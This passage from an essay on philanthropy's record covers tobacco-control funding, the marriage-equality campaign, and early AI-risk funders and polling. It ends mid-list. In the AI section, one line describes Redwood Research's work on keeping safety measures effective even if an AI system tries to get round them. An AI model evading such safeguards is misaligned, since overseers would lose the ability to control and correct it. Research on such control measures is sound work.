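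2. A 10% price rise reduces smoking by 6% among people under 18, 3% at ages 18 to 24, 2% at 25 to 34, and 1% from 35 onwards.
3. A complete indoor smoking ban reduces smoking by 10%. Workplaces account for seven points of this, restaurants for two and bars for one. Weaker laws have smaller effects.
4. The effects multiply. If a tax cuts smoking by 5% and a ban by 10%, the share of smokers left is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so smoking falls by 14.5% and not 15%.
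5. The model runs twice, once with the laws of January 1993 frozen in place and once with the changes that governments actually made up to mid-2009. The difference is the estimated effect.
6. To count deaths, the model multiplies the smokers and former smokers at each age by their extra risk of dying compared with people who never smoked.

| Policy change | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Deaths averted by 2010 | Deaths averted by 2063 |
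|---|---|---|---|
| State and federal taxes | 2.4 million | 17,000 | 894,000 |
| State smoke-free laws | 1.7 million | 19,000 | 674,000 |
| Both | 4.0 million | 39,000 | 1.6 million |
| Both, plus the 1998 settlement's price rise | 5.3 million | 60,000 | 2.1 million |

The last row gives the figures people usually quote. They include the effect of the 45 cents a pack that companies added to wholesale prices after the settlement. That increase was not a tax or a smoke-free law, and it accounts for about a quarter of the reduction in smokers and a third of the deaths averted by 2010.

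About 97% of the 2.1 million averted deaths come after 2010, because smoking usually kills people decades after they start. The 2.1 million figure is therefore a forecast, and it depends on taxes keeping up with inflation until 2063. The federal tax has stayed at $1.01 a pack since 2009, while consumer prices have risen by roughly half.

Chaloupka and colleagues give good reasons why their estimate may be too low. They left out city and county laws, advertising campaigns, help with quitting, and deaths from second-hand smoke, and they used a cautious estimate of how dangerous smoking is. But some of their assumptions could make it too high. In the frozen scenario, where the laws do not change, people keep starting and quitting smoking in the same patterns as in 1993 for seventy years. The effect of smoke-free laws is also less certain than it is in the model, since some comparisons between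 states show no clear effect on adult smoking.

Chaloupka had also received research funding for years from the campaign whose benefits he was estimating, and the foundation published the report. This is a reason to check the assumptions, but not to dismiss them, because many economists with no connection to the foundation have found similar effects of price.

### How much credit the foundation deserves

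The model compares new laws with old ones but does not show which laws the foundation's money helped to pass. In 2009 the foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation, led by a former federal deputy inspector general, to assess the whole programme. According to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the evaluators concluded that it was "not possible to categorically attribute or allocate a fair share" of the results to any one funder. They had tried to calculate a share but gave up, and compared the task to working out how much of a winning football team's score belongs to the coach.

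Part of the difficulty was that the foundation had made grants in 48 states, leaving hardly any for comparison. By the mid-1990s, every state also had some federal money for tobacco control. The evaluators found that the total number of state laws rose with the level of grants, but they could not link particular laws to particular grants. According to the Global Family Research Project, the evaluation of the Campaign relied on interviews with officials, journalists, researchers and advocates. Interviews can show that people respected the Campaign, but not what they would have done without it.

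Evaluators of a smaller programme in Tucson, Arizona, had no control group, so they could not tell how much of the fall in smoking there was due to the programme. Smoking among seventh- and eighth-graders fell from 20% in 1996 to 13% in 2000, and the evaluators calculated that the programme had cost $3,789 for each young person who quit or never started. In a national survey, smoking among eighth-graders fell from 21% to about 15% over the same years, so Tucson may have seen little more than the national decline.

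Despite their own warning, the evaluators also divided the foundation's $700 million by the years of life the policies would save, and got $29 per year of life. The calculation gives the foundation all the credit, but it is still useful because the result is so low that the foundation could deserve very little of the credit and still have spent its money well. With 1% of the credit, it would have paid $2,900 per year of life. With 10% of the credit, and counting only deaths averted by 2010, it would have paid about $10,000, which is still cheap by the standards of modern medicine.

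Soskis was more sceptical about the evidence than about the programme. He found that the evaluations made strong claims about what each grant achieved but rarely explained how the grants achieved it. General histories of the tobacco wars hardly mentioned the foundation, though some were published too early to judge it. He also pointed out that smoking had been falling since the 1960s. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*, which usually credits donors generously, likewise says it is unclear what would have happened without the foundation.

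The long-run figures give these doubts some support. In the government's National Health Interview Survey, the share of adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to 25.5% in 1990, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, and then to 20.6% in 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. The decline was slower during the foundation's campaign than before it. That doesn't prove the campaign failed, since the remaining smokers may have been more heavily addicted, and cigarettes had become cheaper in 1993. The evaluators' best evidence is on teenagers. Smoking among high-school students was rising when the foundation started, reached 36% in 1997 and then fell to 20% by 2007. But for much of that time the American Legacy Foundation, a charity created by the 1998 settlement, was spending $100 million to $200 million a year on anti-smoking advertisements.

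I suspect the foundation brought many state taxes and smoke-free laws forward by a few years and made some of them stronger. Campaigners in California and Massachusetts had won without the foundation, but states where health charities had less money would probably have taken longer.

In 2003 Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, the new president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF), decided to wind down its tobacco programme and focus on childhood obesity. The laws survived, but Soskis found that the local coalitions tended to fade once the grants ended. The non-smokers' groups of the 1970s had lasted on their members' money, but many of the coalitions evidently had no other funders. The foundation later returned to tobacco control, first with a three-year programme that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013) announced, and then with a ten-year strategy focused on the groups tobacco harms most.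 CCHE's *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025) found that small local organisations in the movement were still at a disadvantage in getting money.

### The industry's research

The tobacco companies had been funding science for much longer than the foundation had. In January 1954 they published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over the next four decades. Its first scientific director was the geneticist Clarence Cook Little.

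Much of the research was ordinary biology by respected scientists, on questions such as how tumours develop or whether some people inherit a tendency to cancer, and most of it was not fraudulent. It helped the companies because it rarely tested whether cigarettes killed people, and as long as research continued they could say that the question was open. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contained the words "Doubt is our product." Critics of AI companies now warn of the same tactic.

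In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal papers that leaked from Brown & Williamson soon afterwards showed that its staff had thought otherwise for decades. John Slade, a doctor with a research grant from the foundation, had been collecting industry documents and patents that treated cigarettes as a way to deliver a drug. The Food and Drug Administration cited his work in 1996 when it claimed the power to regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked this power, and Congress granted it in 2009. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

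The companies also spent far more on marketing than anyone spent opposing them. They spent $12.5 billion on advertising and promotion in 2002, when the Campaign had a budget of about $15 million. They also paid for advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. In 2006, researchers on a project partly funded by the foundation found that teenagers who had seen more of these advertisements were more likely to say they would smoke in future.

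Both the foundation and the tobacco companies paid for research they hoped to use. Chaloupka counts a network of advocates ready to use the results among the advantages of the foundation's funding. But the companies hid results that went against them, while the foundation's researchers published estimates that other economists could test. More than 100 studies have now found that higher prices reduce smoking.

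### The Johnson & Johnson shares

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation held much of its endowment in Johnson & Johnson shares, and from 1996 a subsidiary of the company sold a nicotine patch, Nicotrol, without prescription in American shops. Smokers' rights campaigners accused the foundation of pushing smokers towards products that would make it money.

Chaloupka and colleagues cite evidence that higher cigarette prices increase sales of nicotine replacement, so the company could have gained from the foundation's work on taxes too. This weakens the reply that only a small part of the tobacco budget, between about 12% and 18% by the foundation's figures, went to helping people quit.

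A better reply is that the scheme would have made no financial sense. If the foundation had owned 5% of the company, nicotine products would have had to add $14 billion to the company's value for the foundation to recover its $700 million. Those products were a very small part of a business with more than $20 billion in annual sales. The foundation is also legally separate from the company, although former Johnson & Johnson executives have sat on its board. The tobacco industry regarded the foundation as an adversary, according to SourceWatch's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation*, part of a collection of pages that the American Legacy Foundation funded.

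The charge therefore doesn't explain why the foundation took up tobacco. A subtler bias is still possible, since people with ties to a drug company may be too quick to see drugs as the way to quit, when most former smokers have quit without them. The foundation's grantees should have disclosed the connection whenever they recommended nicotine replacement.

### Smoking today

Smoking has fallen faster since the foundation's main campaign ended than it did during the campaign. Between 2009 and 2023 the adult smoking rate dropped by almost 0.7 percentage points a year. Some of this decline is probably the delayed effect of earlier taxes and smoke-free laws, which discouraged a generation of teenagers from starting. Many smokers have also switched to electronic cigarettes, which Chaloupka and colleagues did not include in their model.

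Forecasters had expected about 36 million Americans to be smoking in 2063, even with the new policies, but the number had already fallen to about 28 million by 2023. If other forces would have reduced smoking this much anyway, the policies will prevent fewer than 2.1 million deaths. About 11% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2023, according to the National Health Interview Survey, roughly a quarter of the rate when Surgeon General Luther Terry published his report in 1964.

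## Marriage equality since 1993

In 1990 three same-sex couples in Hawaii applied for marriage licences, and the state refused them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, the leading gay-rights law group, both declined to take their case. A local lawyer who had once worked for the ACLU agreed to sue for half his usual fee, which the couples raised from small donors in Hawaii. In 1993 they won the first major victory for same-sex marriage in the United States. Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that refusing the licences was sex discrimination, and that the state would need a compelling reason to keep refusing them.

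The national groups had reason to be cautious. In 1986 the US Supreme Court had upheld Georgia's sodomy law in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and many gay-rights lawyers concluded they had to win over the public before risking another big case. Evan Wolfson, a lawyer at Lambda, disagreed. The historian Nathaniel Frank writes in *Awakening* (2017) that Lambda fired Wolfson for pressing it to take the Hawaii case, then rehired him. Soskis notes that the organisation Wolfson later founded gives a friendlier account, in which Lambda let him drop most of his other work to advise the couples' lawyer.

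Large donors deserve little credit for this breakthrough. Foundation grants for all gay and lesbian causes only reached $1 million in 1987, and the funders later famous for backing marriage equality were not yet involved.

The ruling provoked a backlash. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and by 2000, thirty states had passed laws against recognising them. Hawaii's voters amended their constitution in 1998 to let the legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples. Same-sex couples could not marry in Hawaii until the legislature changed the law in 2013.

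### A matching grant that nobody matched

Staff of the Haas, Jr. Fund asked Wolfson in 2000 how they could help gay people, and he persuaded them to back marriage. According to Soskis, the fund offered $10 million over four or five years if other donors would match it. They would not, so it gave the $2.5 million that launched Freedom to Marry. Soskis had not confirmed all of these figures, and Wolfson, in *Philanthropy’s Role in the Marriage Win* (2015), describes the $2.5 million itself as a challenge grant. In both accounts, other foundations stayed away. Wolfson admits that "We were wrong" to expect a respected foundation with no particular link to gay causes to bring in others.

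The fund was therefore ahead of the public, other foundations and much of the gay-rights movement. Freedom to Marry ran on $1.2 million to $1.5 million a year until 2009, mostly from foundations. Without the fund, Wolfson would probably still have started an organisation, but a weaker one.

### Tim Gill and the Civil Marriage Collaborative

In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Lawyers from Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders, a regional group that the Haas, Jr. Fund supported, won the case. Three months later San Francisco's mayor began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples in defiance of California law. Republican strategists saw an opportunity, and in November 2004 voters in eleven states passed constitutional bans, with about 70% in favour on average. Some Democrats blamed the issue for their loss in the presidential election,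 and some gay-rights groups wanted to retreat.

Several rich gay donors decided to spend more instead. The most influential was Tim Gill, who made his fortune selling publishing software. He started a foundation after Colorado's voters passed a measure against gay-rights laws in 1992, and by 2017 he had given $422 million to gay-rights causes of all kinds. He also set up the Gill Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group, to defeat hostile state legislators. It targeted 70 candidates in 2006, and 50 of them lost, though Democrats did well everywhere that year. Gill spent $1 million helping Democrats win New York's senate in 2008. When the senate still rejected same-sex marriage in 2009, he helped unseat three senators who had voted no, and the bill passed in 2011.

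This was a more forceful use of wealth than paying for advertisements about gay couples, because many voters choose a legislator on other issues. Voters still chose their representatives, but few could have known that a donor in Colorado had targeted the election.

Foundations began pooling their money in March 2004 through the Civil Marriage Collaborative, whose founders included Gill's foundation, the Haas, Jr. Fund, the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Institute. In its first year it gave $935,000 to 17 organisations in ten states. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018) reports that the collaborative grew from 11 funders to 14 and pooled about $20 million over its life. The money could go only to 501(c)(3) work, mainly public education.

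### How much did the campaign cost?

Wolfson says philanthropy invested $120 million in the marriage campaign, while the Collaborative's 14 partners say they invested $153 million. The figures must cover different spending, since the partners could not have given more than all of philanthropy did. Of the partners' total, $20 million came from their pooled fund. The rest was their own grants, probably including money for legal and gay-rights groups that worked on marriage among other things. Soskis thinks Wolfson's count is narrow because it leaves out general giving to gay rights, which also helped. Most likely, Wolfson counted only grants made specifically for marriage and the partners used a broader definition, but neither has published a breakdown that would confirm this.

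Both figures also leave out most of the money for ballot campaigns. Supporters of same-sex marriage raised about $44 million to fight California's Proposition 8 in 2008 and nearly $42 million for four state votes in 2012. Adding these to the partners' $153 million gives roughly $240 million. That total may count a little money twice, and it still omits many individual gifts and lawsuits.

Opponents of same-sex marriage raised about $39 million for Proposition 8 and $11 million in 2012. Soskis attributes nearly half of the Proposition 8 money to the Mormon Church, whose leaders had urged members to donate. Including the earlier bans would probably make the two sides' totals look more evenly matched, because supporters had much less money then.

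Some figures cited for individual donors are larger. Soskis says Gill's foundation gave more than $300 million "toward the marriage equality campaign", but this must cover all its gay-rights work, since it is twice what the 14 partners together claimed. Inside Philanthropy's *The Marriage Equality Hall of Fame* (2014) credits the foundation with giving about $250 million to gay rights in general.

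### The 10-10-10-20 plan

In early 2005 Gill's foundation and the Haas, Jr. Fund brought 26 leaders of gay-rights organisations to Denver. Rodger McFarlane, a former naval officer who worked for Gill, reportedly told them that nobody would leave the room without a plan. A working group spent the next few months writing one, with Matt Coles of the ACLU as the main author. It divided the fifty states by what campaigners could realistically win:

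- Ten states would allow same-sex couples to marry.
- Ten would offer civil unions, which carry most of the legal benefits of marriage.
- Ten would give couples some lesser recognition, such as domestic partnerships.
- In the other twenty, campaigners would try to build organisations and shift opinion.

The plan was for campaigners to lobby friendly legislatures and to sue first in states where judges were sympathetic and opponents could not easily overturn a ruling by referendum. They would ask Congress or the Supreme Court to settle the question nationally only after enough states had changed. This order was meant to avoid two risks. A premature case could produce another *Bowers*, and a nationwide ruling that came too early might provoke a constitutional amendment banning same-sex marriage.

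Every major gay-rights group endorsed the plan, probably sooner than they would have without pressure from the funders. The plan's main effect may have been to stop the groups from giving up after 2004. The campaign soon stopped following it closely, because events moved faster than expected and activists sued in states where nobody had first worked to win over the public.

### Opinion, money and events

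The support figures below come from Gallup (2026), which asked the question in May in most years, but in March in 1996, February in 1999 and August in 2005.

| Year | Support | Money | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | No large funder | Congress passes the Defense of Marriage Act |
| 1999 | 35% | Gill sells his company and turns to giving | Vermont's highest court orders equal benefits for same-sex couples |
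| 2004 | 42% | The Collaborative gives $935,000 | Massachusetts couples marry; eleven states pass bans |
| 2005 | 37% | The Collaborative raises its grants to $1.5 million | Leaders agree the 10-10-10-20 plan |
| 2006 | 42% | Gill Action targets 70 candidates | Arizona's voters become the first to reject a ban |
| 2007 | 46% | The Haas, Jr. Fund starts an $8 million programme with religious groups | Massachusetts legislators reject a ban |
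| 2008 | 40% | $44 million against Proposition 8, $39 million for it | California's voters pass Proposition 8 |
| 2009 | 40% | Hollywood donors fund a federal lawsuit | Maine's voters overturn a marriage law |
| 2010 | 44% | Freedom to Marry raises $2.5 million | A federal judge rules against Proposition 8 |
| 2011 | 53% | Freedom to Marry raises $4.9 million | New York's legislature approves same-sex marriage |
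| 2012 | 50% | Freedom to Marry raises $8.5 million | President Obama endorses same-sex marriage; supporters win four state votes |
| 2013 | 53% | Groups spend $2 million on publicity before the Supreme Court rules | *United States v. Windsor* |
| 2014 | 55% | Freedom to Marry raises $12.2 million | Federal judges strike down many state bans |
| 2015 | 60% | The Collaborative closes | *Obergefell v. Hodges* |

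Support for same-sex marriage rose by 17 percentage points from 1996 to 2010 and by another 16 from 2010 to 2015. Freedom to Marry raised more than three-quarters of its nearly $60 million in those last five years, so at first sight the money seems to have sped up the change.

But the order of events makes this less convincing. The largest rise came between May 2010 and May 2011, before Freedom to Marry had spent most of that money. Gallup's *For First Time, Majority of Americans Favor Legal Gay Marriage* (2011) found that the whole increase that year was among Democrats and independents. Some of the rise was probably chance, since support was back down to 48% by December. Causation also ran the other way. Wolfson says the campaign's growing success attracted more donors.

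Some defeats also coincided with falls in support, which dropped five points between May 2004 and August 2005 and six points between 2007 and 2008, but recovered each time. A funder who judged the campaign on two or three years of polling might easily have given up on it.

### From rights to love

California's highest court legalised same-sex marriage in May 2008, and about 18,000 couples married before voters banned it that November by passing Proposition 8 with 52% of the vote. Early polls had led supporters of same-sex marriage to expect an easy win, but they lost despite raising more money than their opponents.

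Since 2005, Gill's foundation had been paying for research on why voters rejected same-sex marriage. One survey found that 57% of people thought gay Americans did not share their basic values. In 2006 the Collaborative and its partners began funding long interviews, focus groups and tests of advertisements in California. After the defeats in California and Maine, Thalia Zepatos of Freedom to Marry and the pollster Lisa Grove reviewed more than 85 data sets from earlier campaigns.

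They concluded that campaigners had been making the wrong argument. Advertisements had listed the rights that marriage gives a couple, such as inheritance and hospital visits. Straight voters associated their own marriages with love and commitment, so hearing about benefits led them to think that gay couples wanted something else. The new advertisements talked about commitment and often showed relatives of gay people describing how they had changed their minds, which gave hesitant viewers someone like themselves to follow. Campaigners also stopped saying "same-sex marriage", because it suggested a different kind of marriage.

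In one encouraging early test, support for same-sex marriage rose by eleven points in a California media market after a week of an advertisement designed to create empathy, while support in a comparison market stayed flat. The test area included the only county in Southern California that later rejected Proposition 8. But a trial with one test market and one comparison market cannot separate the advertisement's effect from that of other local events that week, and the county may already have leaned towards same-sex marriage.

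By 2012, opponents of same-sex marriage had won statewide votes in more than thirty states. That November, supporters used the new message and won all four votes. Maine, Maryland and Washington legalised same-sex marriage, and Minnesota rejected a ban. Freedom to Marry put more than $5 million into the campaigns. The wins don't show how much the message mattered, because national support had already reached about half, Obama had recently endorsed same-sex marriage, and supporters had nearly four times as much money as opponents.

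### What the evaluators found

The Collaborative commissioned an evaluation of its work in the four states. The evaluators thought the evidence was strongest in Maine, where only 501(c)(3) groups were campaigning on marriage between 2010 and early 2012. Support there rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011, and stayed at about that level until the vote. The Collaborative gave $1.6 million to the work in Maine, nearly half of it in 2010 and early 2011.

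Soskis counts this among the best evidence that philanthropy made a difference, but it looks much weaker beside the national polls. Gallup's figure rose 13 points, from 40% in May 2009 to 53% two years later, or eight points if the lower reading from December 2011 is more accurate. Maine's rose only six. The work may still have helped, since Maine's voters started from a higher level of support and had just been through a hard campaign, but there is no way to tell without a similar state where nobody spent the money.

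In Washington, campaigners estimated that spending nearly $1.5 million on educating the public had raised support by one to three points. Supporters won by more than seven points, so they would probably have won without that spending. In Maryland, the evaluators stressed the role of Governor Martin O'Malley, who lent the campaign his pollsters and raised much of its money. Obama's endorsement probably mattered there too, because support among Black voters nationally rose by as much as ten points almost immediately afterward.

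### The canvassing study

In December 2014 *Science* published what looked like much better evidence. Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia, reported an experiment with canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. According to the paper, a single conversation of about twenty minutes with a gay canvasser raised support for same-sex marriage, and the change lasted at least nine months and spread to other people in the household.

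David Broockman and Joshua Kalla were planning a similar study but could not get nearly as many people to answer their surveys as LaCour had claimed. They and Peter Aronow examined his data and found that the starting opinions closely matched those in an older national survey. The survey company he said he had used had never heard of the project. *Science* withdrew the paper in May 2015 at Green's request. LaCour stood by his findings but admitted making false statements about paying participants and about his funders, which he had said included the Haas, Jr. Fund.

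The canvassing itself was real, and the Center had developed it after Proposition 8 by returning to neighbourhoods that had voted for the ban and asking people why. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published a genuine test of the technique, on attitudes to transgender people in Miami. Canvassers talked for about ten minutes with some voters about times when other people had judged them for being different, and with others about recycling. Among the 501 voters who took part, those who had the first kind of conversation were less prejudiced afterwards than those who had talked about recycling, and the effect lasted three months. The technique worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, which contradicted LaCour's claim that only gay canvassers had a lasting effect.

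Four years later the pair reported further experiments, mostly about unauthorised immigrants, with 6,869 voters. Arguments alone changed nothing, but conversations in which both people shared experiences without judging each other reduced hostility for at least four months. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

These experiments support the campaign's decision to replace arguments about rights with personal stories, although none of them measured opinion on marriage. They also make canvassing an unlikely explanation for the national change. Support rose from 40% to 60% between 2009 and 2015, an increase of nearly 50 million adults. That is far more people than canvassers could have met, and most of those they did meet would have changed their views only slightly.

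### The lawsuits the main funders opposed

In 2009 Chad Griffin, a political consultant, set up the American Foundation for Equal Rights to challenge Proposition 8 in federal court. He hired Ted Olson and David Boies, who had argued against each other in *Bush v. Gore*. Nine major gay-rights groups published a letter opposing any such lawsuit. Griffin sought money from Gill's network of donors, but Gill called the idea naive at a fundraising event. The director Rob Reiner and other Hollywood donors gave $3 million to $5 million to start the case. Supporters of the 10-10-10-20 plan, which a few rich donors had also funded, then complained that a few rich people in California were hijacking their strategy.

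That same year Edie Windsor, a widow in New York, asked gay-rights organisations to help her challenge the Defense of Marriage Act. She had paid more than $600,000 in taxes that a surviving husband would not have owed. The organisations told her it was the wrong time. Roberta Kaplan, a partner in a corporate law firm, took the case without a fee, and the ACLU joined later.

The Supreme Court decided both cases in June 2013. It struck down the part of the Act that denied federal recognition to married same-sex couples, and dismissed the appeal over Proposition 8 on procedural grounds, which restored same-sex marriage in California. Lower courts then used *Windsor* to overturn one state ban after another. By April 2015 same-sex couples could marry in 37 states, and that June the Court extended the right to all fifty in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, by five votes to four. Private lawyers had started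 the *Obergefell* cases in three of the four states involved.

These victories are evidence against the funders' judgement about timing, but not against everything they paid for. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote both opinions, cited the states that had already changed their laws, and he was known to worry about courts moving too far ahead of the public. If the Court had reached the main question in 2009, it might have ruled the other way. Karnofsky (2018), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, calls the evidence on the insiders' strategy mixed, partly because the eventual success makes risky decisions look wiser than they were.

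Established gay-rights groups won important cases in Massachusetts in 2003 and California in 2008, but they turned away the Hawaii couples and Windsor. A funder who relies on such groups to choose cases may miss some of the best opportunities. The Hollywood lawsuit succeeded partly because its backers could go to other donors when the first ones refused.

### Should marriage have come first?

Many gay activists did not want marriage to be the priority. Some thought it was a patriarchal institution that they should reject. Others put safety and fighting discrimination at work first. Those goals would also have been more popular, since more than 80% of Americans told Gallup in 1996 that gay people should have equal job opportunities.

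Funders helped the movement settle on marriage as its goal. Bridgespan's *Marriage Equality* (2017) credits them with bringing the movement's leaders together to narrow their goal from equal protection in general to marriage. Inside Philanthropy quotes David Bohnett, an early donor, as saying that another, the food heir James Hormel, insisted on marriage: "This is where we've got to go." A researcher at the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy described the movement's leaders as mostly white, well-educated men, who had more to gain from marriage than gay people who could not find a job or a place to live.

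This resembles what Francis calls movement capture, but only loosely. Wolfson had the idea of pursuing marriage before the Haas, Jr. Fund did, and the couples in Hawaii had forced the issue without any large donor. Marriage and civil unions also received only 9.8% of foundation grants for gay-rights causes between 1970 and 2010. Wolfson says that most of the later money came from donors who had not funded gay rights before, so it did not reduce what was available for other work. He had an interest in saying so, but foundation giving to gay-rights causes did grow quickly over the period.

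The neglected goals took longer, however. In an interview republished in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR, 2014), Matt Foreman of the Haas, Jr. Fund pointed out that employers in 29 states could still fire people for being gay. Same-sex couples could already marry in 17 states. The Supreme Court banned such dismissals nationally in 2020, five years after *Obergefell*. Wolfson had argued that marriage would open the way to other rights, and it may have, but the critics were right that some people would risk losing their jobs soon after they married.

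### How much credit the donors deserve

Soskis thinks private money probably hastened the result. He is less sure about nearly every particular contribution, because the donors' work coincided with a large change in how Americans saw gay people. The most common reason people gave for changing their minds was that they had come to know someone gay. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who knew a gay or lesbian person rose from 61% in 1993 to 87% in 2013. Gill himself says the most important cause "by far" was the growing number of people who came out to friends and relatives.

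At least half of the change came from individuals changing their minds rather than from one generation replacing another. Soskis cites research by the Williams Institute, a donor-funded centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, which found that support grew fastest in states that had legalised same-sex marriage. The laws may have changed opinion, or states may have legalised same-sex marriage where opinion was already moving fastest.

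Karnofsky concludes that the methods might not work for a cause without a similar cultural trend behind it. The campaign's best message depended on voters having a gay son, colleague or neighbour. Many of its donors, including the Republican investor Paul Singer, were gay or had gay children, and five of the 25 people who gave Freedom to Marry more than $100,000 were Republicans. Few other causes have potential supporters in both parties and nearly every family.

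The money probably brought the result forward by at least a few years, though nobody can show it from the evaluations. Even that modest acceleration may have mattered more here than in most campaigns, because the Court later lost its majority for marriage equality. Kennedy, the fifth vote in *Obergefell*, retired in 2018, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, another of the five, died in 2020. President Trump replaced both with more conservative judges. If the case had arrived five or six years later, it could well have lost, and couples in states such as Alabama and Mississippi might then have waited decades.

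### Since *Obergefell*

The Collaborative closed after the ruling, as its founders had intended, and Freedom to Marry closed soon after. More than 800,000 same-sex couples had married by 2025. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring states to recognise marriages from other states even if the Supreme Court reversed *Obergefell*, but not requiring them to issue licences. In 2024 California voters removed Proposition 8 from the state constitution, and Hawaii voters repealed their 1998 amendment.

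The agreement between the parties has broken down, however. In May 2026, 87% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 37% of Republicans told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legal. The 50-point gap between Democrats and Republicans exceeded the record 47 points that Gallup had reported a year earlier. Overall support has fallen six points since 2023, which is only slightly more than chance could produce between two polls of about 1,000 people. But support has fallen in each of the three years since, and the drop among Republicans is much too large to be due to chance. Gallup notes that the Republican drop came as conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes. Republicans have also become less accepting of transgender people over the same period.

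Opponents have also returned to the courts and legislatures. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that lawmakers in at least 11 states used their current or most recent sessions to introduce measures calling for a ban, most of which made little progress. Tennessee's House voted to let private citizens and organisations refuse to recognise same-sex marriages, and Idaho's House asked the Supreme Court to reverse *Obergefell*. A similar number of states have considered measures to protect same-sex marriage. In November 2025 the Court rejected, without explanation, an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky official who had refused to issue marriage licences. Justice Clarence Thomas has called for overturning *Obergefell*.

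## AI risk funders and public opinion since 2000

When the Haas, Jr. Fund took up same-sex marriage in 2000, most Americans already opposed it. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher aged 20, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became one of the first organisations to work on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Hardly anyone had an opinion about that danger, and the institute's first donors weren't paying to prevent it. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the institute first tried to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and turned to the risks only in 2005.

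### Small donors, 2000 to 2014

The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), depended on a small group of private donors and spent well under $1 million in most years of the 2000s. Its lead donor was PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build AGI, and Thiel became its first investor. The same circle therefore funded some of the earliest warnings about AGI and one of the first serious attempts to build it.

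The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the other early centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 with money from the computing author James Martin. The institute mostly produced academic papers, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and began donating to Yudkowsky's institute. He then helped found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, near Boston, in 2014. His giving later grew much larger. By his own accounts, it funded about $44 million in grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, most of them concerned with AI and other existential risks.

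Some who later became important funders were not yet convinced. In 2012 Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and advised donors not to support it. Within five years he was directing far more money to the field.

National pollsters did not regularly ask about AI risk in this period. The public ignored the cause, so donors faced no opposing majority. Donors also had very little influence outside their own circle.

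### Musk and Open Philanthropy, 2015 to 2022

The first large gift for work on AI risk came in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. That summer the institute chose 37 research projects from about 300 applications in an open competition. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Because of Musk's gift, 2015 is the best date for the entry of large funders into the field.

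In December 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. But OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk in 2016, mostly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and had granted about $330 million by 2023. Two of its best-known grants were $55 million to open a policy research centre at Georgetown University in 2019 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over the OpenAI grant. Critics say it helped the company speed up AI development and so increased the danger. Moskovitz has replied that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from other donors, and that the grant may have given people worried about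 safety more say in how the company was run. If he is right that the money was easy to replace, the grant did little harm, but its value depends entirely on what Karnofsky achieved as a director.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists what the later grants bought:

- Tests of whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies and government institutes now use some of these before a system's release.
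- Epoch AI, a group that publishes data on how fast AI is improving.
- Redwood Research, which works on keeping safety measures effective even if an AI system tries to get round them.
- Training. One programme says 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and another has taught more than 4,500 people.

This is a funder's account of its own successes, and it lists products rather than any reduction in risk. Campos and Schiff think this problem is hard to avoid because donors trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe have no past catastrophes to learn from.

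The next large sums came from two cryptocurrency fortunes. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that it sold for about $665 million, twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on the field by 2023. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million within months to AI safety and several other causes. His exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Many grantees lost funding they were counting on or had to return money they had received.

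By this time there was some polling. Monmouth University found in 2015 that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The first detailed survey came in June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov question 2,000 American adults. They worked with a governance centre inside Bostrom's institute, so AI risk funders had helped support the organisation behind the poll. Its main results were:

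- 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management.
- 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.
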